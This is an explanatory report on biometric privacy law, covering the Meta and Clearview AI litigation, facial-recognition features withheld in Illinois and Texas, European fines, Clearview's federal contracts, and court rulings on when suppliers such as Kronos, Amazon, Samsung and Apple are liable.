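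The Illinois suit also changed more conduct than the Texas one. The Texas judgment forbids Meta to break the state's biometric law, which Meta already had to obey, and sets up a procedure for future disputes. Meta can tell the state about a planned product and ask it to agree that the product is lawful. If the state objects to something Meta has not disclosed, the state must notify Meta and spend 60 days trying to reach an agreement before it sues. *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion* (Hendrix, 2024) concluded that Meta was unlikely ever to face such a suit again. That seems a little strong, since the state can still sue after the 60 days. But Meta, unlike most companies, now has a chance to fix a violation before it risks a penalty.

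The digital rights group EFF points out that Texas also dropped a demand that Meta destroy the models it had trained on Texans' faces. EFF wants individuals to be able to sue. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have let them, but the current statute leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

The advance review could be useful because the state can protect passers-by before a product launches, while a payment ten years later cannot undo the scans. Its usefulness depends on how closely the attorney general's office examines the products, and the companies' disclosures may never become public.

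Amendments to the Texas statute took effect in January 2026. One protects people who appear in other people's photographs: a picture of someone online no longer implies her consent to a scan unless she posted it herself. Other changes help companies. The law now exempts biometric data used to develop or train AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific person. It also exempts systems for preventing fraud, security incidents or other illegal activity, and a store that scans every shopper to catch thieves could try to rely on this exemption.

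### What companies kept out of Illinois and Texas

Companies have also withheld features where the law is strict. In early 2018 millions of people were using Google's Arts & Culture app to match their selfies with museum portraits. People in Illinois and Texas could not, and Google would not explain why, according to CBS News' *Not everyone can snap a selfie*. The app remained available in Washington state, which had passed a biometric law a year earlier, so such a law was not enough by itself to deter Google.

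| Feature | Where the company withheld it |
|---|---|
| Google's art selfie match (2018) | Illinois, Texas |
| Face recognition on Google's Nest doorbell (2018) | Illinois |
| Wyze's Friendly Faces, for home cameras | Illinois, Texas, Portland, Quebec |
| Ring's Familiar Faces, for doorbells (2025) | Illinois, Texas, Portland, Quebec |

The source for the Wyze restriction is *Friendly Faces*, a customer forum thread. Gizmodo reported that Google kept face recognition off its Nest doorbells in Illinois, but Texas later sued Google over face recognition on another Nest device. This suggests that Google feared Illinois plaintiffs more than a Texas attorney general who had never enforced the state's biometric privacy law. By the time Amazon's doorbell company Ring launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, Texas had collected its first billions of dollars, and Ring didn't offer the feature in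 either state. Its help page cites "specific legislation" as the reason.

Ring's Familiar Faces feature lets doorbell camera owners name regular visitors so that alerts identify who is at the door. It is off by default. When an owner turns it on, the camera scans everyone who approaches, including, according to EFF, postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies. A Ring spokesperson said camera owners are responsible for following state law on consent, according to Android Authority. In practice, this leaves homeowners to get signed consent from people such as the mail carrier.

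The decision to withhold the Familiar Faces doorbell feature in Illinois is the clearest evidence so far that a rule on use can protect third parties. The company and product are the same elsewhere, but the feature does not scan a mail carrier in Chicago and may scan one in Richmond. The Chicago carrier did not have to know about the feature, prove anything or hire a lawyer to be protected. The protection ends at the state line, and it works only against companies large or cautious enough to worry about a lawsuit.

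The art app is a much weaker case for these laws. It only needed to scan the face of the person holding the phone, who could have agreed on the screen. Christopher Dore, a lawyer at the firm that sued Facebook, called Google "overly cautious," with some justification. Illinois and Texas residents lost a harmless amusement without gaining much. Doorbell owners lose something more practical. One Texan on the Wyze forum had paid for a subscription and spent a long time setting up his cameras before a pop-up told him that he could not use the feature. Knowing who is at the door could matter a lot to someone with poor eyesight or memory.

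### The suits of 2026

Outside those states, the scanning went ahead and people sued. In June 2026, a Virginia resident filed a proposed class action over Ring's Familiar Faces, Hale (2026) reported in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*. Google faces three similar suits over Nest cameras. A court has combined them, and Virginians brought at least one, according to Levine (2026) in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*.

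These plaintiffs have no statute like Illinois's to rely on, which weakens their case. In September Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss it. According to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), the companies argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces and could not use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers had not authorized. The first argument will be a problem for almost any passer-by, who can seldom prove that their face was scanned.

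Facebook discarded an unmatched face signature almost instantly, while Amazon said in 2025 that Ring might keep unnamed faces for up to six months, according to Biometric Update. By June 2026 Amazon gave the figure as 30 days, according to Ferra.ru (2026), a Russian technology site. This difference between the two systems may matter in court because the reasoning that defeated Zellmer's claim fits a stored face less well.

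Meta is back in court too. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused it of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for a face recognition system intended for its smart glasses, Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*. The accusation is unproved, but if it is true, Meta's retreat from face recognition lasted less than five years. Pesenti had written in 2021 that the company would keep exploring the technology for its future devices. Facebook can also reverse its deletion of a billion templates by computing new faceprints from the photographs, which it kept.

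Facial recognition in glasses would be harder to keep out of one state than facial recognition in a doorbell. Ring can block the feature at a street address, but a visitor can wear glasses from Indiana into Chicago, so Meta would have to switch it off by location. The people the visitor looks at could not tell whether Meta had done so.

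## Clearview AI, a face search engine built from public photographs

Facebook computed faceprints from pictures that its own members uploaded. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, uses software to copy photographs of faces from other people's public web pages, including social media accounts, a practice called scraping. The software stores a faceprint of each photograph with a link to the page. A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of that person, along with the links.

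Judge Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a federal appeals ruling, that the links may expose a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name. In September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that could find possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

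In May 2022 Clearview claimed to have more than 10 billion faceprints and expected to reach 100 billion within a year. It missed that target, but by February 2026 it was advertising more than 60 billion images. The people in those images did not sign up to be included, and most have probably never heard of the company.

Few outsiders knew about Clearview until The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. It had licensed its app to about 2,200 customers, including police departments, private companies and individuals, according to Wainer's *Take It at Face Value*. Some of the private companies wanted to identify people in surveillance camera footage. Plaintiffs later alleged that Clearview had also let political allies, including members of Congress, use the database. Police officers could get free trial accounts without their employers' knowledge.

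### The 2022 order in Illinois

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Some of the groups worked with sex workers or with survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault, who can be in danger if a stranger identifies them with a face search engine. The plaintiffs sued under the state's biometric privacy act and asked for an injunction rather than damages. The two sides settled after Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case.

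Meyerson signed the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) on May 11, 2022. It bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access to the database anywhere in the United States, unless Clearview meets the Illinois Act's consent rules or an exemption in the Act applies. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains further promises.

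| What Clearview agreed to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| No access for private companies or individuals nationwide, outside the Act's consent rules and exemptions | Permanently, unless the law changes |
| No access for Illinois state and local agencies, including police | Until May 11, 2027 |
| No access for private entities in Illinois, even exempt ones | Until May 11, 2027 |
| Filtering out photographs with Illinois location data | Until May 11, 2027 |
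| An opt-out form for Illinois residents | Indefinitely, unless the law changes |

The order's main achievement is its ban on private customers. A store in Ohio cannot use Clearview to identify a shopper, and the shopper is protected without having to know about the order or do anything. The consent rules give Clearview little room to sell to private customers, since it would need a written release from each person in the database. The exemptions give it more room. Clearview mentioned banks and their affiliates when it announced the settlement, so a bank outside Illinois might still become a customer.

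Clearview also said that the settlement did not change its current business of serving government agencies. That was largely true, because it had already stopped selling to private customers before it signed, but the order barred it from starting again.

The bar on Illinois police went further than the Act itself, which does not apply to state and local agencies. The ACLU won it by suing the supplier, and could not have won it by suing the government, according to Don Zoufal, a legal advisor to the Illinois police chiefs' association, quoted in ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*. But the bar lasts only five years, so Illinois police departments can become customers from May 2027. The ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs also promised not to sue over Clearview's business practices in future. They can ask a judge to relax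 that promise for Illinois agencies only if the law changes to restrict such sales.

The protections for individual Illinois residents are weaker. To opt out, a resident has to send Clearview a photograph of herself, which it uses to block her from search results and, "to the best of Clearview's ability," from future collection. Clearview has to compute a faceprint from the photograph, because its software must recognize her face to exclude it. Residents also have to know that the opt-out form exists, and Clearview paid $50,000 to advertise it, less than half a cent for each person in the state. Clearview's filter for Illinois photographs depends on location data, so it would miss a Chicagoan's holiday pictures from Florida and any photograph without location data.

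Clearview agreed to delete the faceprints it had made while it was selling to private customers, but the agreement lets it recompute them from the photographs while it works under an exemption. The plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would do this or already had, so the deletion changed very little.

It is hard to know whether Clearview has obeyed the order. There seem to be no reports of a breach or of a motion to enforce the order, but the agreement does not provide for audits or compliance reports. Only the parties can go to court over it, so an Illinois resident who opted out can't enforce the order herself. She also can't run a search to check whether her face still comes up.

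### A class action against a company that could not pay

The Times article also led to many class actions, and a federal panel sent eleven of them to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. The plaintiffs sued Clearview, its two founders and the department store chain Macy's, a Clearview customer. The class consisted of everyone in the United States whose biometric data had ever been in Clearview's database, which could include almost anyone with a picture online.

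Residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia had claims under their own states' laws, though only the Illinois law was about biometrics. Everyone else relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up gains it made unfairly at other people's expense.

The Illinois claims alone were far more than Clearview could pay. At the Act's minimum award of $1,000 per person, the state's roughly 12.7 million residents could have claimed nearly $13 billion, while the class's lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. An earlier round of settlement talks had collapsed because Clearview couldn't make a large payment. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, attested that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

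This is a weakness of any law that relies on damages. Clearview's potential liability grew with the number of faces it collected, while its income depended on how many customers it signed up. Facebook could afford to pay $650 million, but because copying photographs is cheap, a small company can violate the rights of millions of people without having enough money to compensate them.

The two sides therefore agreed that Clearview would pay the class with part of the company. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would get the value of a 23% stake, which further investment could dilute in the same way as the founders' shares. At the $225 million valuation, the stake was worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to an outside buyer or, by September 30, 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since Coleman gave the deal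 final approval in March 2025.

The cash was probably worth much less than the stake. To produce $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $304 million of revenue in two and a half years, which is more than the estimated value of the whole company. Its revenue is confidential, and Coleman approved the deal without examining the revenue figures.

Class members in Illinois would get ten shares of the settlement each, those in California, New York or Virginia would get five, and those living anywhere else would get one. The table shows approximate payouts before lawyers' fees if the fund were worth $51.75 million and every American were in the class.

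| Home state | Shares | Payment if everyone claimed | Payment if one in 100 claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 | 70 cents | $70 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | 35 cents | $35 |
| Any other | 1 | 7 cents | $7 |

The deal put no new limits on Clearview's business. Attorneys general of both parties, from 22 states and the District of Columbia, opposed it for this reason and because the money was so uncertain. By July 2025, a coalition of states was asking for at least an opt-out for the whole nationwide class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

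### Why the appeals court rejected the settlement

Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with the help of the advocacy group Public Citizen. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*, reported that the Seventh Circuit judges had some misgivings at the January 2026 hearing but pressed the objectors' lawyer for an alternative, because the company might go bankrupt and pay nothing.

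On July 13 the court vacated Coleman's approval and sent the case back to her because of how the lawyers had divided the money. The fund was fixed, so a larger share for someone in Chicago meant a smaller one for someone in Cleveland. Every class representative who supported the settlement came from one of the four favored states, and no lawyer represented only people in the other states, so nobody who could claim only a single share had agreed to accept one.

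The judges did not find the ten-to-one ratio unfair. They accepted that the Illinois claims were the strongest and wrote that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. But because the nationwide class had no representative in the bargaining, they could not tell whether the ratio should have been ten to one or three to one. A new settlement will need separate representatives and lawyers for that class.

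The court also saw a possible "red flag" in the change of representatives. All eight original representatives refused to accept the deal. By then they had left with a departing lawyer, and lead counsel replaced them with four people who agreed to it. Hamilton told Coleman to consider the reasons for the change if the parties settle again, and to look at Clearview's finances herself.

According to lead counsel, lawyers for the original representatives had suggested three other strategies: settle for an injunction alone and spend the available cash on legal fees, keep litigating even if it bankrupted Clearview, or sue Clearview's customers as a group.

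An injunction alone would have served the class better than a few dollars each if Clearview had agreed to one, but the court thought the company was unlikely to give up its business model. Bankruptcy might have closed Clearview, but it might also have put the database up for sale. Suing customers would have solved the money problem, since a chain like Macy's has much more money than a start-up, and it would have targeted the companies that ran the searches. But many customers were police departments, and those in Illinois were exempt.

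### No injunction, and victims as shareholders

Hamilton also addressed the objectors' other arguments, because they could otherwise have led to a second appeal. The objectors said a fair deal had to stop the scraping. He answered that only Illinois residents could sue under the Illinois Act, so the Act could not support a nationwide injunction, and that the order the ACLU had won already gave the objectors much of what they could get.

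Everyone else's unjust enrichment claim was speculative because Clearview had copied photographs that were already public. The usual remedy for unjust enrichment is money rather than an injunction, and because the rules differ from state to state, a nationwide injunction would be "just about impossible" to write. To get one, the class would almost certainly have had to win a trial, which might have used up Clearview's remaining money.

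Weissman and Claypool argued that paying the class in equity tied the victims' compensation to "the continuation and expansion of the invasion of privacy" they had sued over. The class would get more money if Clearview signed up more agencies and scanned more faces, and might get nothing if a legislature put the company out of business. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* describes the deal as requiring class members, in effect, to endorse the activity they alleged was unlawful.

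Andersen explained that the class's percentage could not be too large because it might scare off the investors Clearview needed "to survive and to thrive." The settlement thus depended on protecting the company's growth. Class members also had no say in the company, since the relief was purely monetary. With voting shares, they could at least have pushed for an opt-out.

The court answered that Clearview could not pay any other way, so the realistic alternative to an uncertain stake was a substantial risk of bankruptcy, in which the class would be last among the creditors. It added that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. As states passed new privacy laws, the court noted, Clearview had extended its opt-out to places like California and Virginia or stopped doing business in a state. The court left the question of whether Clearview's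 business should exist at all to legislators. Coleman had pointed out that the database helped solve crimes and clear people whom the police had wrongly accused.

The answer about money is convincing, since a judge can't make a start-up pay what it does not have. Victims who reach an ordinary settlement with a company that stays in business also depend to some extent on its survival, but the equity deal makes that dependence plainer and stronger. Hamilton mentioned a partial remedy from a law review article by Margaret Schaack, a market in which class members could sell their shares to one another. Someone who did not want to profit from face searches could then take a small payment and leave. It would still be odd for a privacy suit to end with some of the victims holding a financial stake in the defendant's success.

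The answer about the law may be weaker than it looked in July, because more than two months later the same appeals court read the Illinois Act's exemption for government contractors narrowly in the Union Pacific case. Clearview's position in the ACLU settlement was that it worked under that exemption. Clearview scrapes photographs for all its customers at once, and none of them can currently be Illinois agencies. It is still unsettled whether the exemption covers work for federal agencies. Illinois residents might therefore have a good argument that the scraping breaks the Act, and any new settlement could take that argument away from them.

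### Fines in Britain and Europe

European regulators could fine Clearview without a class of plaintiffs or proof that anyone had lost money, but the fines have been hard to collect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over the company's use of British residents' images. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power over it in this case. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from October 19 to 21, 2026, and does not seem to have ruled yet.

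The dispute is about whether the UK GDPR, Britain's adaptation of the EU's data protection law, covers an American company with foreign customers. The law applies to a company abroad if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Britain. Clearview says it does not monitor anyone, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). It also argues that its work for foreign police and security agencies puts it outside the law.

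*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the reply from Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the regulator's side. The group argues that only governments can claim state immunity, and that a private company does not acquire it by selling to them. This is the better argument if the law is to protect the people in the photographs, because otherwise a company could scrape the faces of a whole country and avoid that country's privacy law by choosing governments as its customers.

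In Illinois, too, Clearview's move to government customers gave it a legal defense. The order in the ACLU's case pushed it toward the customers that privacy laws are most likely to exempt, and those customers have more power over a person than a department store does.

Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which hasn't yet decided whether the fine was justified. Clearview may not have to pay before 2027, five years after the fine, if it ever does. The deletion order worries the company more. Burt reports Clearview's argument that the order could end its business, presumably because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it lives in Britain.

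The Italian, French and Greek regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. Three years after the Italian fine, an Italian commissioner, Guido Scorza, was still working with American authorities to notify the company of it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Regulators can usually seize a company's assets or threaten its access to customers, but Clearview appears to have few of either in Europe. *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article by Vlačihová, treats the company as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law and concludes that the test is going badly.

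### Federal customers

Clearview's government business is growing in the United States. Its largest known contract is with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agency's investigators paid Clearview $224,000 in 2020 to serve their Dallas office and signed a three-year, $2.3 million deal in 2021. In September 2025 they agreed to a contract worth up to $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. It ran for one year with three optional extensions, and ICE committed $3.75 million at the start. If the agency uses every extension, it will spend about three times as much per year as under the 2021 deal.

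The contract covers the sexual exploitation of children and assaults on law enforcement officers. The case for the first use is strong because investigators often have a picture of an abused child but no name, and officials say that identifying the child quickly can determine whether they rescue her. The second use is much broader. It could include people who scuffle with officers at protests, and an innocent bystander in the same footage might also end up in a search.

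| Agency | Purchase |
|---|---|
| ICE | Up to $9.2 million from September 2025 |
| Customs and Border Protection | $225,000 for 15 one-year licenses in 2026, after $45,000 for two Border Patrol sectors in 2025 |
| US Army | $75,000 |
| FBI | $18,000 |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs | Six accounts sought in 2026 for missing-person cases |

The Army and FBI figures come from Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*, which also lists the US Marshals Service as a customer. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published its notice. Both the bureau and ICE intended to buy from Clearview without competitive bids. Clearview still has local customers too, including the police at Nashville's airport, who have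 used the system since May 2020, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

These sums are small for the agencies, but they buy broad access. Fifteen licenses at $15,000 a year let Customs and Border Protection analysts search more than 60 billion images of people who are not suspected of anything. The contract makes these searches part of the agency's everyday intelligence work, beyond individual investigations.

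The federal contracts include some controls. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that Clearview must send Customs and Border Protection a monthly list of users by name, with their logins and number of searches. That is an improvement on free trials given to officers without their bosses' knowledge. A supervisor could use the list to spot an officer who runs far too many searches, but not to tell whether he looked up a suspect or an ex-girlfriend.

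It is unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, completed the privacy review that its own rules call for. In February 2025 the department removed its 2023 directive on face recognition from its website without saying whether the policy still applied.

The Illinois order expressly lets Clearview serve federal agencies, including those in Illinois. An ICE agent in Chicago can therefore run a face through Clearview, which the city's police cannot do until May 2027. Opting out should still help Illinois residents, because the agreement requires Clearview to block them from all search results, whoever runs the search. People in most other states have neither the temporary bar on local police nor a court-ordered way to opt out.

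## Suppliers sued over their customers' use

Clearview copied its photographs itself, so the people in them had an obvious company to sue. With most biometric systems, one company supplies the equipment or software and another uses it on people. BNSF, which used such a system, unsuccessfully blamed its gate contractor. Suppliers have made the opposite argument, that only the customer who scanned people should be liable. In Illinois, whether that argument succeeds depends mostly on where the data goes.

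### Possession, collection and control

The Illinois Act has no separate rules for suppliers and their customers. Any private entity "in possession of" biometric data must publish a retention policy, and any that wants to "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" it must get consent.

The Act does not define these words, so judges have used dictionaries. Illinois courts take "collect" to mean receive or gather from a number of sources, and "capture" to mean take, seize or catch, according to FindLaw's text of *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, an August 2026 Seventh Circuit ruling. The Illinois Supreme Court concluded in the White Castle case that the Act's verbs all mean to gain control. Possession also means having control of something, or holding it at one's disposal.

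When an employer collects a worker's fingerprint and sends a copy to the company that made the time clock, each company has its own duties. It is harder to say what a supplier owes if it built the clock but never received the data.

### Time clock makers

Kronos supplied timekeeping systems to thousands of Illinois employers. An early suit over its fingerprint clocks went partly in its favor. A worker at Brookdale Senior Living sued both her employer and Kronos. In 2019 Judge Coleman, who later handled the Clearview class action, dismissed the claim that Kronos had collected the worker's prints without notice. Coleman wrote that, by the worker's own account, Brookdale had collected the prints with a system Kronos supplied, as Bloomberg Law's *Kronos Gets Privacy Claims Pared Back in Biometric Class Suit* reported.

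Charlene Figueroa and Jermaine Burton, who had punched in on Kronos clocks at two other companies, also alleged that Kronos stored their fingerprint data in its own database and passed it to firms that ran data centers. In *Figueroa et al v. Kronos Incorporated*, Feinerman (2020) let their suit go ahead.

Kronos argued that the Act leaves consent to employers, because it defines a workplace release as one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. Feinerman replied that Kronos would still have had to tell the workers what it was doing. He added that Kronos could have gotten their signatures without meeting them, by requiring employers to agree to obtain consent on its behalf before they could use the clocks.

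Kronos also argued that it had not "actively" collected anything. Another federal judge in Chicago had accepted that argument two months earlier in a suit against a different supplier. Feinerman found the word "obtain" broad enough to cover Kronos, since a company can't store and use data it has not obtained. He saw nothing unfair in a worker suing both the employer and Kronos, because each had broken the Act through its own conduct.

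The workers knew that they were scanning their fingers, but according to the complaint most did not know that they were dealing with Kronos. Feinerman relied on this when he held that they had suffered a real injury, because they had lost the chance to object to Kronos holding their fingerprint data. A warehouse worker can negotiate with her employer, at least in principle, but she has little more connection to the clock's maker than a passer-by does.

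The next year another supplier, PeopleNet, argued that it had no power to get releases from its clients' employees. Its face-scanning clocks sent workers' data back to the company, according to the opinion in *King v. PeopleNet Corporation* (2021). The law firm Orrick (2021) reports that the judge agreed PeopleNet probably could not impose conditions of employment, but refused to excuse the company.

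Holding the data matters more to liability than dealing with the workers. The law firm Ogletree describes a suit against staffing agencies that enrolled workers on time clocks, trained them to use the clocks and monitored that use. The agencies dealt with the workers much more directly than Kronos did, but the court ruled in the agencies' favor because they never gained control of the data.

### What the clock makers paid

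Kronos settled without admitting liability. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval* (2022), it agreed to pay $15,276,227 for about 171,643 workers. That is $89 each, or about 9% of the Act's $1,000 minimum, the same fraction that Facebook paid. The motion also lists what other suppliers had paid.

| Supplier | Settlement fund | People covered | Fund per person |
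|---|---|---|---|
| Kronos | $15.3 million | 171,643 | $89 |
| ADP | $25 million | About 320,000 | $78 |
| NOVAtime | $4.1 million, plus rights under an insurance policy | 62,000 | $66 |
| Jumio, which checks identities | $7 million | About 260,000 | $27 |

As in the Facebook case, only people who filed claims shared the money. The lawyers expected each to receive $290 to $580, but Top Class Actions (2022), a consumer site, later listed a payment of $140 and a third round of $47.23, so more people probably claimed than the lawyers had predicted.

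The settlement left the workers free to sue their employers as well. Sometimes the two defendants settle together. The food service company Compass Group and its co-defendant 365 Retail Markets jointly paid $6.8 million over vending machines that accepted fingerprints instead of cash, according to the law firm Willkie (2022).

A suit against a supplier also reaches workers whom suits against employers tend to miss. Lawyers may not bother to sue a shop with 20 employees, but that shop's workers can share in a settlement with the company that stored their prints. This partly makes up for the Act's reliance on lawyers who choose the most profitable defendants.

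The Kronos class, however, covered only people whose finger scans Kronos hosted. The district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2022) expressly excluded workers whose employers had never used the company's cloud service. The workers' lawyers wrote that they saw "no viable legal theory" for suing Kronos on those workers' behalf. Workers who used the same model of clock could therefore claim from Kronos only if their employer had chosen cloud storage.

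Mealey's *Timeclock Seller, Insurers Settle Biometric Privacy Suit For More Than $1.6M* (2026) reported that another, smaller clock seller and its insurers agreed in May 2026 to pay $1,685,000 to settle a suit.

### Face matching in Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services sells Rekognition, a face analysis service that customers build into their own products. ProctorU, which supervises online exams, used it to check students' identities. Two students sued Amazon rather than ProctorU, and Amazon called the suit a "brazen attempt" to stretch the Act, according to Law Street Media's *Amazon Claims Student's Biometric Data Collection Suit is Impermissible Expansion of BIPA*.

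In July 2023 a federal judge in Washington state refused to dismiss the case. Biometric Update's *Key takeaways from recent BIPA biometric technology vendor decision*, by the defense lawyer David Oberly, explains why. Amazon argued that a company can't practically get consent from total strangers, an argument that had persuaded the trial judge in Zellmer's suit against Facebook. The Washington judge answered that these students were not total strangers, because ProctorU connected them to Amazon.

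Amazon also said that it had done all it could, since its service terms require customers to give proper notice and get consent. The judge was not satisfied, because Amazon could program Rekognition not to run until the person in front of the camera had seen a notice and agreed, whether through the customer's screen or some other way.

This is a sensible answer for an exam, where the student is already sitting at a screen. It would work less well for a shop pointing a camera at its entrance. Amazon could still require the shop to declare that it had everyone's consent, but Rekognition could not verify the declaration.

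A suit against Amazon over the basketball video game NBA 2K took the theory further. Players could scan their faces to create a character who looked like them, and the game's publisher, Take-Two, ran the feature with Amazon's cloud services. Ann Mayhall sued after her 16-year-old son scanned his face, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Loses Round In Facial Recognition Battle With Teen Gamer*. A magistrate judge recommended in May 2024 that the suit go ahead, and the trial judge agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Reaches Confidential Settlement in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2025) reported that Amazon settled on confidential terms in February 2025. No court therefore decided whether Amazon had broken the Act.

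The magistrate judge thought it plausible that Amazon controlled the face data, partly because Amazon's terms let it access or control what customers store. In his blog post *AWS Can't Shake BIPA Lawsuit for Providing Services to NBA 2K*, Eric Goldman argued that the judge had read too much into the terms, and asked whether people really want companies like Amazon to act as "a government deputy" against their own customers.

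Goldman's objection is strong for a company that only rents out storage, because it may not know that a customer's files contain faceprints and would have to look through them to find out. The objection is weaker for Rekognition, because Amazon knows what its own face matching service does. The complaint in the NBA 2K case alleged both that Amazon had stored the face data and that Amazon or its cloud division had computed the face geometry.

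Amazon has won other suits for reasons unrelated to who controlled the data. Cynthia Redd scanned her face through Rekognition to log her hours with Wonolo, a temporary work app. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Web Services Defeats Biometric Privacy Class Action* (2023) reported that a federal judge in Chicago dismissed her suit because Amazon Web Services had too few links with Illinois. The judge did not decide whether Amazon needed her consent. The students had already avoided the jurisdiction problem by suing in Washington, Amazon's home state.

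Suppliers to financial companies have done better. In May 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Amazon and Pindrop, a voice security company, over customer calls to the financial firm John Hancock, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer Calls* (2026). In August the Seventh Circuit held that Nuance, which had supplied voice identification to a financial planning institution, was exempt from the Act, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). The Act exempts many financial institutions themselves, so their callers may be unable to sue either the institution or its supplier under it.

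### Software on the user's own phone

A supplier can avoid most of these arguments if it never receives the data. The Gallery app on Samsung phones scans each saved photo for faces, makes a template of each face and groups photos of the same person. Phone owners in Illinois sued, alleging that Samsung had not asked for consent and that they could not turn the feature off. On August 7, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit. The judges found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the templates had left the phones, or that Samsung could access, change or use them.

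Judge Lee compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that makes a sitter's image appear over a sheet of paper so an artist can trace it. He reasoned that an artist who keeps a folder of portraits has captured those faces, but the company that sold the prism has not. He preferred two earlier rulings that made the same distinction. In a 2024 suit over Windows, a judge had written that the plaintiff confused "providing the tool versus using the tool." In 2022, an Illinois appellate court had rejected a similar claim over fingerprint and face unlocking on Apple devices.

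The comparison is imperfect because an artist decides to draw each face, while the Gallery app automatically measures every face it finds. The 2022 Illinois ruling on Apple also relied partly on users' ability to turn off the features and delete the data, but Samsung's customers said they couldn't turn theirs off. The Seventh Circuit's ruling therefore protects suppliers more than the Apple ruling it followed.

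The plaintiffs also suspected that Samsung's servers received the templates along with backed-up photographs. Lee called this unsupported. He acknowledged that companies know much more about their systems than customers do, but pointed out that plaintiffs can learn a lot from patents and other public documents. That standard is hard to meet when the question is what an app's backup file contains.

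Apple's Photos app sorts pictures by face in much the same way, and on September 30 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in southern Illinois, refused to throw out most of a class action over it (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Apple syncs faceprints to its own servers with end-to-end encryption and says it cannot read them. Rosenstengel held that the encryption doesn't prevent Apple from controlling the faceprints, because Apple can still lock, move or delete them.

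She dropped a group of users whose claims rested only on cropped pictures of faces. She left other questions for trial, including whether the faceprints can identify a person and whether Apple controls the ones that stay on the devices. Nobody disputes that Apple never asked Illinois users for written consent or published a retention policy for this feature.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the cases were at different stages. The Samsung plaintiffs lost before they could demand internal documents, while in the Apple case both sides already had evidence about what the software does. If the Samsung plaintiffs could have shown that templates were going to the company's cloud, they might have gotten further. But the rulings do differ on what counts as control. Lee noted that the complaint did not allege that Samsung could "access, modify, or use" the data, and a company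 that can only move or delete an encrypted file may be able to do little of that. An appeal by Apple would test that question.

Neither ruling gives much protection to the other people in the photographs. Lee described the phone's owner as voluntarily taking pictures of "friends, family, and other passersby," which makes the owner responsible for their faceprints if anyone is. The Act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a friend could in theory sue the phone's owner, though few people seem likely to do so over a photo album.

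### Consent by contract

When a supplier does receive the data, it usually tries to pass the duty to get consent to its customer by contract. Amazon's service terms do this, much as AI companies' usage policies make customers promise not to misuse their products. Having the customer do the work of getting consent can be sensible, because the employer or exam company deals directly with the person. The courts in the Kronos and ProctorU cases rejected only the idea that a customer's promise ends the supplier's own duty.

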